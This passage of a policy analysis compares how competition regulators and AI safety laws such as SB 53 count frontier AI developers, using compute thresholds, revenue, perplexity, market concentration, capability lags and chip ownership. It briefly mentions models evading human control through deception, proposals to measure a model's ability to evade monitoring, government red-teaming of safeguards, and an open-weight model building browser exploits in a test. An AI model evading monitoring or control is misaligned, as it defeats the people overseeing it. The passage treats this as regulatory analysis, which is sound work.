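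| House draft | As in California | As in California |

Safety law already borrows measures of commercial size from the rules on competition and digital markets, but it uses them much more simply. SB 53 uses revenue instead of market share, so nobody has to define a market. A developer with revenue of $600 million counts as large whether it has 90 percent of some market or 1 percent.

### How quickly a fixed threshold fills up

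*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and 2 with more than 10^26. xAI's Grok 3, released that February, was the first to pass 10^26. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, which implies an average of two or three such models per developer.

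To estimate how these numbers would grow, Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing available for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. They then divided this share among larger and smaller models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023 and counted the models above each threshold.

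The median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148. At that median, the higher threshold would cover about 40 times as many models as in April 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections that also rise steeply, from roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 to more than 200 by 2030.

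Training runs have been growing four or five times larger each year. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest run reaches today will be a tenth of the largest run's size in about a year and a half.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. These yearly figures can't be compared directly with the running totals for the fixed thresholds, but the moving threshold captures a fairly steady number each year while the fixed ones capture more and more.

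A regulator with a small staff would probably prefer the moving threshold. A developer might not, because a rival's training run could affect whether its own model was covered. The moving threshold also raises a safety objection, because a model that can help someone build a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when larger models may have pushed it outside the definition.

The forecast also includes a rough measure of concentration, the share of a year's training compute that goes into the single largest run. If that share is 50 percent, at most two developers can carry out a run of that size, while a share of 5 percent leaves room for up to 20. Historical shares range from 46 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 15 percent for Google's Minerva in 2022. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to join the frontier and named Inflection as one of them, although Microsoft had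 hired almost all of Inflection's staff a year earlier.

Kumar and Manning warn that the number of regulated models may differ from their figures. Some developers will offer their models only in China, for example, and companies that modify a regulated model may have duties of their own. Their data also come from a database of notable models, which probably misses some smaller ones.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

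The main criticism of compute thresholds is that they measure the wrong thing. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that a definition based on compute can easily drift from its purpose. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Maldonado adds that distillation produces small models that retain much of a large model's ability, and that newer reasoning models use much of their compute when answering questions, which training thresholds don't count.

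The usual argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and that it is easy to check and harder to manipulate than most alternatives. The California Department of Technology must weigh these qualities in its annual review by considering whether developers can tell in advance if they will be covered, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

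The critics gained unusually good evidence in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may still have taken more.

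If Nesov is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but many of its models are not frontier models. This matters because several of the law's duties apply model by model. Developers must report critical safety incidents that involve frontier models, but the law only encourages them to report incidents that involve other foundation models. McCandlish said that the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face because they relied on the threshold.

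The disclosure also weakens one part of the usual reply, that compute is easy to check. It is easy for the developer and for an official who can see its records, but outsiders can only estimate it, because developers generally keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute, so published counts of models above 10^26 may be too high. Even a threshold that moves with the largest training run could miss a developer that trained a leading model with unusually little compute.

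Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, the lower threshold would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, before any exemption for smaller developers. This seems a reasonable fix for now, although further progress in algorithms would eventually make 10^25 too high as well.

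Legislators have tried to add a second test to the compute threshold. In May 2024, SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 FLOP and also any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test brought in efficient models, to avoid missing a dangerous one. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if the computing had also cost more than $100 million. To avoid burdening harmless models, this cost test would have removed models from the law as computing got cheaper.

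Whether it is worse to cover a harmless model or to miss a dangerous one depends on what the law requires. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks that leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose them. If such a law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer wastes some effort on reports. California is now considering much stronger powers, including emergency shutdown orders, which would make a crude definition harder to defend.

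### Thresholds of capability

Biden's executive order contained a second definition, based on capability, that covered models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities. This definition matches safety regulators' concerns much more closely, but developers could not have applied it by looking up a number.

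SB 53 leaves most of this work to developers. A large frontier developer must set out the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the precautions it will take as a result. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with the same four types of weapon, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't specify which tests developers must use or what scores would meet a threshold.

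Compute and revenue therefore determine which companies must have a safety policy, and each company's own capability thresholds determine what happens to its models. Several developers had such policies before any law required them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with dangerous weapons, though Anthropic had not established that it had.

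A capability threshold can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. However, two developers may set their capability thresholds at different levels, and each has a financial interest in the result. Capability tests also come late, when the developer has already paid for training and has a powerful model on its computers. If the testers fail to bring out an ability that the model has, the model can wrongly appear to fall below the threshold.

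### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This measure falls between compute and a test of dangerous abilities. Under this proposal, developers could adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor what AI does. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

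To measure perplexity, a developer shows the model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that the model gives to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. To compare their models fairly, companies would need to use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide words into tokens.

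Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, even if training compute does not rise. A perplexity limit could therefore cover an efficient model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Perplexity also seems to track progress well. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

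Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss measures the model after pretraining, so it misses everything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

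The figures in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) show that loss can be a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the overall capability measure Anthropic used. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily cheat by changing its training method so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds, from the same reply, that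 developers held back by a limit could spend the time finding better training methods.

The first objection seems the strongest, because OpenAI's models illustrate it. Perplexity captures efficiency gains in pretraining, which SB 53's compute threshold misses, but it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which the threshold counts. Using both would catch more models than either alone, though both could still miss a model that combined efficient pretraining with a modest amount of very effective reinforcement learning.

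Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Of the three additions, only overall capability resembles an ordinary benchmark score. The research speedup describes what is happening inside a company more than it describes any one model.

### Regulating the company

Some proposals go further and define the regulated group mainly by the company. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed state initiative, lists six measures of a company's scale:

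- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI as a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services
- training that uses more than 10^26 FLOP
- more than 500 employees working on AI

It separately requires that the company develop or control systems with frontier capabilities. Compute is only one of the measures of scale, and most of the others would be familiar to a banker or a competition lawyer.

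Research spending is perhaps the most useful item on the list. A spending threshold would cover a laboratory that had raised a lot of money but sold nothing, which a revenue threshold misses, and a developer could not avoid it by keeping each model just under 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for this approach, since it is odd for a rule to cover one Claude model and not another when the same people, methods and security protect both. Many of regulators' concerns, such as whether thieves could steal a model's weights or whether staff can safely report a danger, depend on the whole company. SB 53 already addresses some of them at the company level, for example by protecting employees who raise concerns.

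A company's size may be a poor guide to what its models can do. A high valuation may reflect investors' enthusiasm, and a large staff may work mainly on adding chatbots to office software. The initiative's measures of size alone could therefore cover companies that merely use AI on a large scale. Its separate capability requirement could exclude them, but officials would still have to judge what a frontier capability is.

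California's latest recommendations would widen the group in another way. The Governor of California's November 2026 announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, describes proposals for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The cap would depend on what a company was doing, so it could apply to a small developer that did not yet have a very large model or much revenue.

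In a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A regulator who took that possibility seriously would need to monitor many developers that no current threshold covers.

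## The two counts compared

The two definitions measure different kinds of concentration, and their results can be far apart. Suppose only four developers can build frontier models, and customers would accept only frontier models. If the four sell equal amounts, each has 25 percent of the market and the HHI is 4 × 25², or 2,500. Now suppose customers would also accept models from eight weaker developers. If each of the four has 15 percent of this wider market and each of the eight has 5 percent, the HHI is 4 × 15² + 8 × 5², or 1,100. The first figure is well above the 1,800 threshold in the American merger guidelines, and the second is well below it.

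Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equally sized sellers that would produce the same index. That is 4 in the narrow market and about 9 in the wide one. A safety regulator would count 4 frontier developers in both cases, because customers' tastes don't affect who can build a frontier model.

The market can also be more concentrated than the safety regulator's count suggests. If one of the four developers won 97 percent of the narrow market and the other three kept 1 percent each, the HHI would be 9,412, close to a monopoly, but the regulator would still have four developers to inspect. If a fifth laboratory then trained a frontier model but sold nothing, the regulator's count would rise to five and the HHI would not change.

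### Twelve developers

Real developers are harder to sort, mainly because they seldom disclose their training compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, but the list stops around mid-2025. Epoch calculates the compute directly when a developer has disclosed enough, and otherwise often infers it from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried inferring it this way for models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, so the method can badly overstate the compute of an efficient developer.

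Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that such estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of 30. Nearly all the leading models of the past year have no estimate.

The developers' computing capacity gives some idea of how large a training run they could have completed. According to Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million and one of 10^26 about $170 million. A developer with 100,000 such chips could finish the larger run in about five weeks. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had far more than that by the end of 2025, so the table lists them as having "probably" passed 10^26. This is a guess, because a developer with plenty of chips may still keep most of its training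 runs smaller, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models shows.

No law defines the last column. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it uses Epoch's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For the other developers, the column uses the best recent evidence available. "Est." marks an estimate, and each date shows when the evidence applied.

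| Developer | Sells models | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP, with revenue above $500 million | Near the top in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2025 (est.) | Probably, 2026 (est.) | Yes, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2025 (est.) | Probably, 2026 (est.) | Yes, November 2026 |
| Google | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2025 (est.) | Probably, 2026 (est.) | Yes, November 2026 |
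| Meta | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2025 (est.) | Probably, 2026 (est.) | Fourth in user votes, November 2026 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2025 (est.) | Yes, 2025 (est.) | Yes, 2025 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2025 (est.) | Unknown, 2026 | 6 to 7 months behind in cyber, October 2026 (est.) |
| Moonshot | Yes, 2026 | Probably, July 2026 (est.) | Probably not, July 2026 (est.) | Close in coding, far behind in science, October 2026 |
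| DeepSeek | Yes, 2026 | On the line, April 2026 (est.) | No, April 2026 (est.) | 3 to 6 months behind, April 2026 (own est.) |
| Amazon | Yes, including other developers' models, 2026 | Unknown, 2026 | Unknown, 2026 | No, early 2026 |
| Inflection | A free chatbot, 2024 | On the line, 2023 | No, 2024 | No, 2024 |
| Aramco | No known general sales, 2025 | Yes, 2025 (est.) | No, 2025 (est.) | Unranked, 2025 |
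| Safe Superintelligence | No, 2025 | Unknown, 2025 | No, for lack of revenue, 2025 | Unknown, 2025 |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a current "yes" or "probably" in every column, and Google's place is recent. In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and ranked Google fifth, according to yam News' *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). Four months later, Google was third on one ranking and first on another.

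### Strong models from modest computing

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a company that competes well but barely counts under a compute threshold. Its V4-Pro model uses 49 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The usual formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 percent below the European threshold. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models and then combined their skills in one model. This extra training could easily have taken the total over 10^25.

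The same formula puts the smaller V4-Flash at only about a quarter of the threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning when allowed to reason for long enough. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the base model of V4-Flash's successor matches V4-Pro's with far fewer active weights. A European official who relied on the compute presumption alone could miss such a model, and the Commission would have to designate it by name.

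DeepSeek may not stay small. It has raised or is raising about $15 billion and plans a model with 8 trillion weights, five times as many as V4-Pro. If that model used the same fraction of its weights for each token and the same amount of data as V4-Pro, its pretraining would take about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly five times the European threshold but about half the American one.

Moonshot is harder to place because, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, it has not disclosed how many tokens it trained Kimi K3 on. The article reports that the model uses about 104 billion weights per token, so its training would pass 10^25 FLOP at 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at 160 trillion. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so Kimi K3 has probably passed the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^26 one.

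In August 2026, Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The three had about 2 percent of the five companies' revenue, although DeepSeek alone handled a quarter of the tokens in Vercel's summer figures. At least one of the three must have had annualised revenue above $500 million, so revenue alone would not keep all of them out of the strictest American category for long.

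A large training run does not guarantee a strong competitor, either. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known run as of July 2026. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Inflection reported 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model, which later became the European threshold, less than a year before the CMA found that the company was a weak competitor. The Saudi oil company Aramco is also on Epoch's list, but almost none of its enormous revenue is related to AI models.

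### Companies that sell without training, or train without selling

Cloud companies sell many models they did not train. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Amazon's and Microsoft's own labs appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Amazon can therefore be a large seller in a model market without being a leading developer.

Whose sale it is can be unclear when a customer buys a model through a cloud. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts all the revenue from such sales, while OpenAI, before 2026, counted only 20 percent. If customers had spent $1 billion on each company's models this way, Anthropic would have reported $1 billion and OpenAI $200 million. The choice of accounting method could determine whether a smaller developer falls above or below the $500 million line, and it would distort any market share based on reported revenue.

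Companies that host open-weight models raise a similar problem. Thomas considers whether downloading a model and paying somebody else to run it belong in the same market. If they are separate markets, ten companies that host a DeepSeek model are ten competing sellers in the market for running it, even if DeepSeek is not one of them, while a safety regulator would count one developer.

Some companies are partly developers and partly customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that Thinking Machines used another Kimi model to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Both products give customers another choice, but they might have been worse or arrived later if Moonshot had never released its models. The two companies are therefore not fully independent additions to the number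 of organisations that can build advanced AI.

Safe Superintelligence is at the other extreme. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two co-founders started it in 2024, planning to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Under that plan, it has no share of any product market. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer under California law, but without revenue it would be exempt from the duties that apply only to large frontier developers. Its training compute is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the duties that apply to all frontier developers cover it.

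Every developer has some activity that sales figures don't capture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development. Sales figures reflect the computing that serves users, but not any stronger model that the company uses only internally, even if that model is already writing code or running experiments.

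Keeping models in-house also makes rivals look closer than they are. Suppose a leading developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a rival matches it six months after the release. Customers would say the rival is six months behind, but an official who wanted to know who first had the ability would say it is ten months behind.

### What a six-month lag means

A capability lag can be short enough for customers to ignore and still matter a great deal to a safety regulator. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A lag can then be converted into a gap in task length:

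gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

For a lag of six months, the ratio is 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2. If the leading model can handle tasks that take a person 24 hours, a model six months behind can handle tasks that take a person about seven and a half hours.

Many customers never need more than that. A company that uses AI for jobs of an hour or two might switch to the older model over a small difference in price. The developer in the earlier example, with a margin of 60 percent, would lose money on a 5 percent price increase if it lost more than 7.7 percent of its sales. If customers with short jobs accounted for 10 percent of its sales and all of them would switch, the increase would be unprofitable. That would also protect customers with day-long jobs from the increase, even though the older model is useless to them.

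This protection works only if all customers pay the same price. A developer that could identify the customers with long jobs could charge them more. yam News reports that SemiAnalysis found gross margins above 85 percent on some API sales and heavy users who each cost their employers up to $100,000 a year. Those margins exclude training costs, but they suggest that older models do not tightly limit prices for the most demanding customers.

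A follower also needs enough computing power to serve the customers who want to switch. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it cut its API prices by about a third, according to Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026). But subscribers complained that they quickly reached their usage limits, and one developer calculated that the old subscription had bought nearly twice as much use as the new one. If Moonshot cannot get more chips, it can take only a limited number of customers from the leaders, however good its model is. Open weights help because other companies can host the model.

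For a safety regulator, the lag between closed and open-weight models is mostly warning time. If a leading closed model becomes able to carry out a serious cyberattack in January, a six-month lag gives the regulator until July before anyone can download a model with the same ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag for cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

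GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the leading models but could still do harm. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A buyer might reasonably call GLM-5.3 second-rate compared with the leading models, but the makers of Firefox would care only that its attacks worked.

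Polls by Epoch and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. However, if open-weight models lag by six or seven months, none as good as Fable 5 would have existed by September, so the polls came too early to show what happens after the warning time ends.

The factor of 3.2 assumes that the follower improves as fast as the leader, only later, and that the doubling time holds for the whole six months. If task length doubled every seven months instead, the same lag would be a factor of only 1.8. If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can therefore grow while the lag in months stays constant. DeepSeek's own estimate of a three-to-six-month lag for V4-Pro converts to a factor of 1.8 to 3.2.

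METR's tasks mostly involve software, and its measure requires only a 50% success rate, so the conversion may be quite wrong for medicine or biology, or for a bank that needs the right answer 99 times in 100. Moonshot's results varied widely by subject. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test but was far behind the leaders in science.

Even a correct factor does not measure value or danger. A model that handles tasks 3.2 times as long may be worth ten times as much to one customer and nothing extra to another. Danger can increase in steps, because a model either gives a beginner enough help to make a weapon or it doesn't. If two models both give enough help, the difference in task length may hardly matter, but if only the leader does, a factor of 3.2 greatly understates the difference in danger.

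### Who controls the chips

A third way to measure concentration is by who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That leaves roughly 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

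Those figures imply an HHI for ownership of at least about 1,160 points. The index would be lowest if the other three companies had 12 percent each, which would make the five companies' contribution 25² + 10² + 3 × 12². The true figure is probably somewhat higher, but unless it is much higher, ownership of computing power looks more like the invented market of twelve developers than the market of four. The supply of the chips themselves, which Nvidia dominates, is far more concentrated.

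Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few and rent nearly all their computing from others. Epoch has also estimated how much the five largest users among frontier developers had in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | H100 equivalents (median est.) | Share of the five | Share of a world total of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
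| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% | 4% |

The HHI among the five is about 2,200. When their shares are measured against all the working AI chips in the world, the five contribute only about 330 points, because many other organisations use the remaining 62 percent. Both numbers are rough. The estimate for Google DeepMind could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million, and the world total of 16 million depends on how quickly companies install the chips they buy.

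So a measure based on chips still requires deciding which chips to count. A narrow boundary makes sense if the other chips are busy with work their owners won't interrupt, such as choosing advertisements, and a wider one if a newcomer could rent 100,000 of them for five weeks and train a model above 10^26 FLOP.

The list of users resembles the safety list, since its five companies are the same five marked "yes" or "probably" in the table's column for 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The match is partly circular because most of those entries were guesses based on computing capacity. The list of owners looks more like competition authorities' list of companies that might withhold an important input. It includes Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

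Neither list helps much in finding efficient developers such as DeepSeek. According to Bogaart and colleagues, China has received only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72 percent for the United States. The Chinese figure may be too low, because Epoch's ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers contain numerical patterns matching Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow them to buy. The patterns show which chips created the weights but don't prove that the same chips did the training.

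Rivals also rent computing power to one another. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its own chips, and SemiAnalysis blames that deal for leaving Google short of computing power for its own models. A competition authority would worry about the owner, who could raise the rent or refuse to renew. A safety regulator might want to speak to both companies, because the renter knows what it is training and the owner can switch the machines off.

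Inspecting only the largest data centers would not be enough. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large sites, some still under construction in July 2026, had capacity equal to about 27 percent of the AI computing in use. Only three of the 60 largest were in China.

Concentration in the use of chips may well increase. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch supposes that the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing and that their computing grows a third faster each year than the world total, which would give them about 80 percent within five years. Ownership may stay concentrated too. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware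 and memory* (Shilov, 2026) attributes $811 billion of that nearly $2 trillion to Google. Gahntz expects the suppliers of chips and computing to do well in all four futures, including the one where models become cheap and interchangeable.

### A market drawn around the frontier

A competition lawyer could object that most of these differences come from defining the market badly. An authority does not have to put a model that sorts emails in the same market as one that can work alone for a day. It could define a market for the most capable models, limited to customers whose work needs them, and include laboratories that sell nothing yet because they compete in innovation. The two counts might then match.

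Vipra and Korinek come close to this view. They treat the most capable models as a separate market and recommend two kinds of regulation for the few companies in it, so both kinds of regulator could use the same list of companies. Competition authorities would keep the market open to newcomers, and other regulators would set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, much as they do for public utilities.

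This objection is right about much of the table. A market for frontier models would exclude Inflection and Aramco, and also Amazon unless its own models improved. An investigation like the one into Dow and DuPont could include Safe Superintelligence and the models that companies keep in-house. A frontier-model market would also need some customers to stay with the leaders after a price rise, and the gap between 24 hours and seven and a half hours makes that plausible.

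The two counts differ over the companies just behind the leaders. A market narrow enough to match the list of leaders would leave out Z.ai, because customers with the hardest work would not accept GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 could attack a browser, so a safety regulator would want Z.ai on the list. Widening the market to include Z.ai would probably bring in DeepSeek, Moonshot and several others, and the HHI would fall towards the figure for twelve developers. One boundary could serve both purposes only if models became dangerous at exactly the capability level where customers began to accept them as substitutes, and there is no reason to expect that.

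The boundary would also move for different reasons under each count. When a better model appears, customers with hard jobs switch to it, and the old model drops out of the frontier market. But the old model can still do everything it could before. If its weights are public, it may even become more dangerous, as people find new ways to use it and the hardware to run it gets cheaper.

Innovation competition concerns future products, so a company that trained a powerful model only to trade shares, or a military laboratory that never intended to sell anything, would not count as a competitor. Safe Superintelligence would count only if officials expected it to sell something eventually. There may also be no single frontier to draw a market around. In one future Gahntz describes, general models become interchangeable and different developers lead in particular fields. An authority might then define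 a dozen frontier markets, most of which would pose no special danger.

The two counts would be closest if the lag disappeared or grew to several years. With no lag, customers would accept almost any developer's model, and safety regulators would have to worry about every developer. With a lag of several years, the followers would be poor substitutes and, at least for a while, too weak to do much harm. Developers and researchers reported lags of roughly three to seven months in 2026, which are short enough for many customers to switch but still leave the leaders with abilities that nobody else has.

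## Where the two definitions lead to opposite decisions

Counting the same industry differently does little harm until officials act on the counts. Competition and safety officials could then favor opposite decisions on company deals, open-weight models and the cost of safety rules. Sometimes a developer would get contradictory answers, but in other cases the answers would differ only because the officials were addressing different questions.

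### Anthropic in 2024

In September 2024 the CMA decided that it could not review Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the two companies' share of supply were too small. Anthropic later put its worldwide revenue at the start of 2024 at $87 million a year, or about £69 million at the exchange rate then, so its UK turnover cannot have come close to the £70 million threshold.

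British safety officials were already treating Anthropic as one of a small group of companies that mattered. It was one of seven companies that made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and one of 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

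The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. The institute and its American counterpart then tested an upgraded version before its release in October. They examined the upgraded model's ability to help with biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. They compared it with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, without considering prices or customers.

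The institutes published their results on November 19, 2024. On the same day, the CMA announced that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation (CMA, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024).

The two bodies did not disagree, although they belong to the same government and reached opposite decisions. The CMA never found that Anthropic was unimportant, and the institute had no opinion on who should own Anthropic's shares. The CMA was worried about such deals. The Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* recalls the CMA's earlier warning about an "interconnected web" of partnerships. The mismatch was between these worries and the thresholds the CMA had to apply.

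There was still a gap between the two bodies. Amazon had gained a right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but nobody had to consider whether an investor with that right might push a laboratory to release models too soon. Ministers could have examined Anthropic's ownership under a 2021 law that lets them call in deals on national security grounds without any turnover or share test, but national security covers only part of what the institute tests for.

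### Would the UK tests exclude Anthropic now?

The UK's merger control thresholds changed in January 2025. BCLP's *New year new UK merger control thresholds* reports a higher turnover threshold and an exemption for small companies. An earlier official proposal, BEIS's *Annex 3 reforms to merger control*, exempted companies with UK turnover below £10 million. Parliament also added a test aimed at large buyers.

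| Test | In 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's UK turnover | Above £70 million | Above £100 million |
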